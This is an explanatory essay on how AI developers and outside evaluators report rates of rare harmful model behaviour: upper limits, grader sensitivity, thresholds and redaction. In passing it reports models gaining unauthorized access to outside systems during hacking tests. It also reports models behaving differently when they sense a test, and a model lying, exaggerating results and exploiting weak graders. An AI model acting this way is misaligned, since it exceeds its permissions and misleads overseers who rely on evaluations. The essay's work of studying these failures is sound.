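A denominator can mislead if it includes cases in which the event was almost impossible. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from transcripts the first search missed. It also describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

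Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider search included many tests and training runs unrelated to hacking. It is a fair summary of everything Anthropic searched, but a poor estimate of the risk in the next hacking test with a misconfigured network.

The wider search also found all four known incidents. This is mildly reassuring about its sensitivity, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

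Other results compare one model with another. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests drawn from real use and from people trying to make it misbehave. That comparison helps someone decide whether to upgrade, but it isn't enough to calculate how many harmful responses Astra would produce per day.

Developers mostly describe the likelihood of the most serious risks in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" as part of its case. Using words is defensible here, because a model either has such a hidden fault or doesn't, and counting responses can't give the probability that it does. But one of the report's supporting claims rests on Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for misbehaviour, and how reassuring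 a clean result is depends on what those tests could have detected.

### What METR found missing

METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, made this its main criticism. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because the training or safeguards had worked. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than a public reader would form.

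The complaint wasn't new. In a March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed most strongly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In May, METR (2026) judged that another section of an Anthropic risk report, on automated research, didn't adequately support its conclusion.

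In the March review, METR drew some of its confidence from several weeks of public use without a major incident. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks gave the model a chance to do serious harm and what share of incidents anyone would have noticed. If monitors catch half of all incidents, detecting none in a million risky tasks would rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 6 in a million, while detecting none in 10,000 would rule out only rates above about 6 in 10,000.

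### What laws and official guidance ask for

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The law doesn't specify sample sizes, intervals or detectable rates, so a developer could probably comply with a summary that contains no numbers.

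Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluations should be valid and reproducible. This standard is helpful because nobody can reproduce an evaluation without its prompts, settings and sample sizes, but developers still have a lot of freedom in which statistics they report.

Technical guidance is more specific about statistics, but the International Network's guide leaves out tests of how often a model misbehaves, and NIST's report is about accuracy rather than harm.

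### The event, the prompts and the settings

An evaluator should define the harmful event and its threshold precisely enough that another grader would label the same responses the same way. Otherwise, two evaluators can agree about the risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, while Anthropic believed they had not.

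Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. After such a change, a developer should report results for at least one model under both the old and new thresholds, so that readers can tell whether an apparent improvement comes from a safer model or a looser threshold.

The description of the prompts should include their source, their dates and any groups of users left out. Dates matter because a model's rate of misbehaviour can vary while it is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the variation between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt while the model was in use may explain some of this.

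The reported settings should include the temperature, system prompt, tools and safeguards, and ideally the exact wording of any test instructions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a test that tempts a model to cheat, then added an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and peralice calls it tentative, but a nearly fivefold difference from one line is large enough that reports should describe such instructions.

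### Counts and upper limits

The report should give the number of harmful responses, the total number of responses and the number of separate prompts, along with an exact confidence interval for the harmful-response rate. If no responses were harmful, it should give the upper limit of about 3/n instead of the interval.

Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A report can make this kind of warning concrete by stating an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit applies only to the setting tested, but it shows how high the failure rate there could be even if the test found no failures.

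Large samples can be too expensive, especially for agents. peralice tried only one line with Fable 5.2 for this reason. A report should still state the highest rate of harmful outputs that its sample can't rule out, which is easy to calculate and matters more when the sample is small. If all 43 of the UK institute's runs had been clean, they would have ruled out only rates above about 7%.

Evaluators can also state in advance the lowest rate they expect to detect. Williams and colleagues did so for new kinds of misbehaviour, registering a threshold of about 3 in 100,000. This figure should allow for failures the grader misses. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the lowest detectable rate doubles.

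### The spread over prompts

Readers also need to know whether the risk is spread thinly over all prompts or concentrated in a few. The evaluator can report the share of prompts with a harm probability above, say, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, estimated from repeated responses by calculating the shares in each posterior draw. If repeating every prompt is impractical, the evaluator can retest the prompts that failed and a random sample of those that passed.

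A developer can publish the distribution of failure rates across prompts without listing the riskiest prompts. Such a list would help anyone who wants harmful answers, but an attacker learns very little from knowing that one prompt in 1,000 fails more than half the time, since the hard part is finding that prompt. The developer can show the prompts to an outside evaluator, who can then confirm the figures.

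Some numbers are sensitive on their own, such as how many attempts it takes to get usable instructions for a weapon. For these, a developer could publish only an upper limit on the rate. Readers would lose some precision but could still compare the limit with the number of requests the model receives.

### Severity, coverage and the grader

A rate at a single threshold is one point on an exceedance curve. Anthropic reported one such rate for Claude Mythos 5.2, after scoring transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The model scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Reporting the share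 of transcripts at each score wouldn't provide that estimate, but it would show whether the increase came from borderline or extreme transcripts.

The far end of an exceedance curve can look more precise than it is, because a smooth line there may rest on one or two responses. The evaluator should stop the measured curve at the most severe level that several responses reached, and give only an upper limit on the probability beyond that level. The report can also include estimates from importance sampling or extrapolation, labelled as such, with their assumptions and no more than one significant figure. Angell and colleagues' figure of 1 in 8 million for one request would belong with these estimates, since nobody has checked it by direct sampling.

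A coverage comparison should name the reference distribution, the region compared and the kinds of output the evaluator excluded as unacceptable. If the reference distribution isn't named, "no loss of diversity" may mean only that a model is as narrow as its predecessor.

The report should also give the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the model tested, and the number of flagged responses that people checked. When harm is rare, these figures can matter more than the sample size.

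Finally, the developer should multiply the rate by the expected number of responses. At a million responses a day, a rate of 0.001% means ten harmful responses a day. Most people would find it hard to say whether the rate is acceptable, but they can form a view about the daily number.

### A specimen for model C

Suppose an evaluator collects 100,000 responses from model C and finds 100 disasters. A short table can report everything on the list. The retests and grader checks are invented but plausible.

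| Item | Result for model C |
| --- | --- |
| Event | A response that scores 10 or less, confirmed by a person |
| Prompts | 100,000 messages drawn at random from one recent week of traffic, one response to each |
| Settings | Temperature 1, standard system prompt, no tools, no outside filters |
| Disasters | 100 in 100,000, or 0.10% (95% interval 0.081% to 0.122%) |
| Retests of the 100 prompts that failed | 10 disasters in 10,000 new responses, no prompt failing more than twice |
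| Retests of 100 prompts that passed | 10 disasters in 10,000 new responses, no prompt failing more than twice |
| Share at or below a score of 60, 50, 40 and 20 | 2.4%, 0.16%, 0.10% and 0.10% |
| Share below 10 | None observed, so under about 0.003% with 95% confidence |
| Coverage compared with model A | 0.88% of responses above 95, against 4.8% for A: a ratio of 0.18 (0.17 to 0.20) |
| Grader | 200 responses flagged, 100 confirmed; caught all 300 known disasters in a separate test |
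| Expected disasters at a million responses a day | 1,000 (about 810 to 1,220) |
| Average score | 75.93 (75.88 to 75.99) |

The retests suggest that C's risk is spread evenly across prompts. On retry, the 100 prompts that had failed did so at the same rate as the prompts that had passed. If half the failures had come from prompts that always fail, about 50 of those 100 would have failed on every retry.

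The severity rows show that hardly any of C's responses score between 10 and 40, so its disasters are a separate kind of failure rather than the bottom end of its ordinary mistakes. A developer would therefore look for a different cause.

The entry for the grader is probably the least certain. The grader caught all 300 known disasters, which implies that it misses at most about 1% of disasters like those, but the ones it misses in real traffic may look different. The coverage entry is also limited because it compares only scores. A full report should add a measure of content, such as how much the good responses differ in meaning.

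If short answers cost a cent each, the 120,000 responses would cost $1,200, and people would have to check only 200 flags in the main sample. The same design would be impractical for a coding agent that works for hours on each task, so the evaluator would have to accept much wider intervals.

### One number for ranking

Many readers want a single number to rank models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described their overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The measure covers deception, cooperation with misuse and other misconduct. An overall level is good for spotting broad changes, but not for spotting failures that are very rare.

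If a ranking table has room for only one safety figure, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be better. For the same observed rate, a larger test gives a lower limit. A model with no disasters in 1,000 responses has an exact two-sided upper limit of 0.37%, which is worse than C's 0.122% even though C had 100 disasters. Nobody yet knows whether the less-tested model is safer than C, though a reader might find its lower ranking unfair.

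Even this figure depends on the threshold, since C looks safer than A at a score of 40 but more dangerous at 20. Evaluators should therefore choose the threshold before they see which model it favours, and state it in the column heading of any ranking table.

### Pressure to improve the metric

Once a metric affects sales or regulation, developers will try to improve it, and some ways of doing so don't make the model safer. A developer could add easy prompts to dilute the rate, define the event more narrowly, or train the model on situations that resemble the test.

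peralice's results show how a good score might mislead. On a benchmark of situations that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. Yet Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, exaggerate its results and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. This comparison is informal and doesn't show that Anthropic trained for the test, but it is a good reason to doubt that a low rate on recognizable tests carries over to other work.

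A metric is harder to game if evaluators keep the definition of harm fixed and draw new prompts from recent traffic each time. It also helps to register a forecast before looking at the real rate and then publish both, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. A developer who had improved only the test result would then have to explain why the real rate was higher than the forecast. This comparison doesn't protect against gaming when a harm is too rare to appear in either sample.

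### What developers and outsiders can each report

Some items on the list require access that only developers have.

| Item | Developer | Outside evaluator with ordinary access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Recent private traffic | Public chat logs or the evaluator's own prompts |
| Counts and upper limits | Yes | Yes, for those prompts |
| Spread over prompts | Repeated sampling, or importance sampling with exact probabilities | Repeated sampling only |
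| Coverage | Any reference, including unreleased earlier versions | Human text and available models |
| Grading | Can include the model's full reasoning | Usually the visible answer only |
| Expected events | From real volume | Only for an assumed volume |

Seeing the model's reasoning may matter less than one would expect. When Williams and colleagues replayed public WildChat conversations, their forecasts of misaligned behavior were off by an average factor of 2.5 if the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1 if it couldn't, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Representative prompts are harder to replace, and OpenAI acknowledges that developers have an advantage in getting them. An outsider's report should therefore not present a rate measured on public logs as the rate in current use.

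Evaluators with inside access face limits on what they can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

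The terms vary. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

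Every outside report should include a statement like these, covering who could veto or edit the report and whether anything withheld affected the conclusions. Harm rates are easier to disclose than most of the evidence METR handles. A developer can keep every prompt and response confidential and still allow the evaluator to publish the number of failures, the number of attempts and the upper limit.
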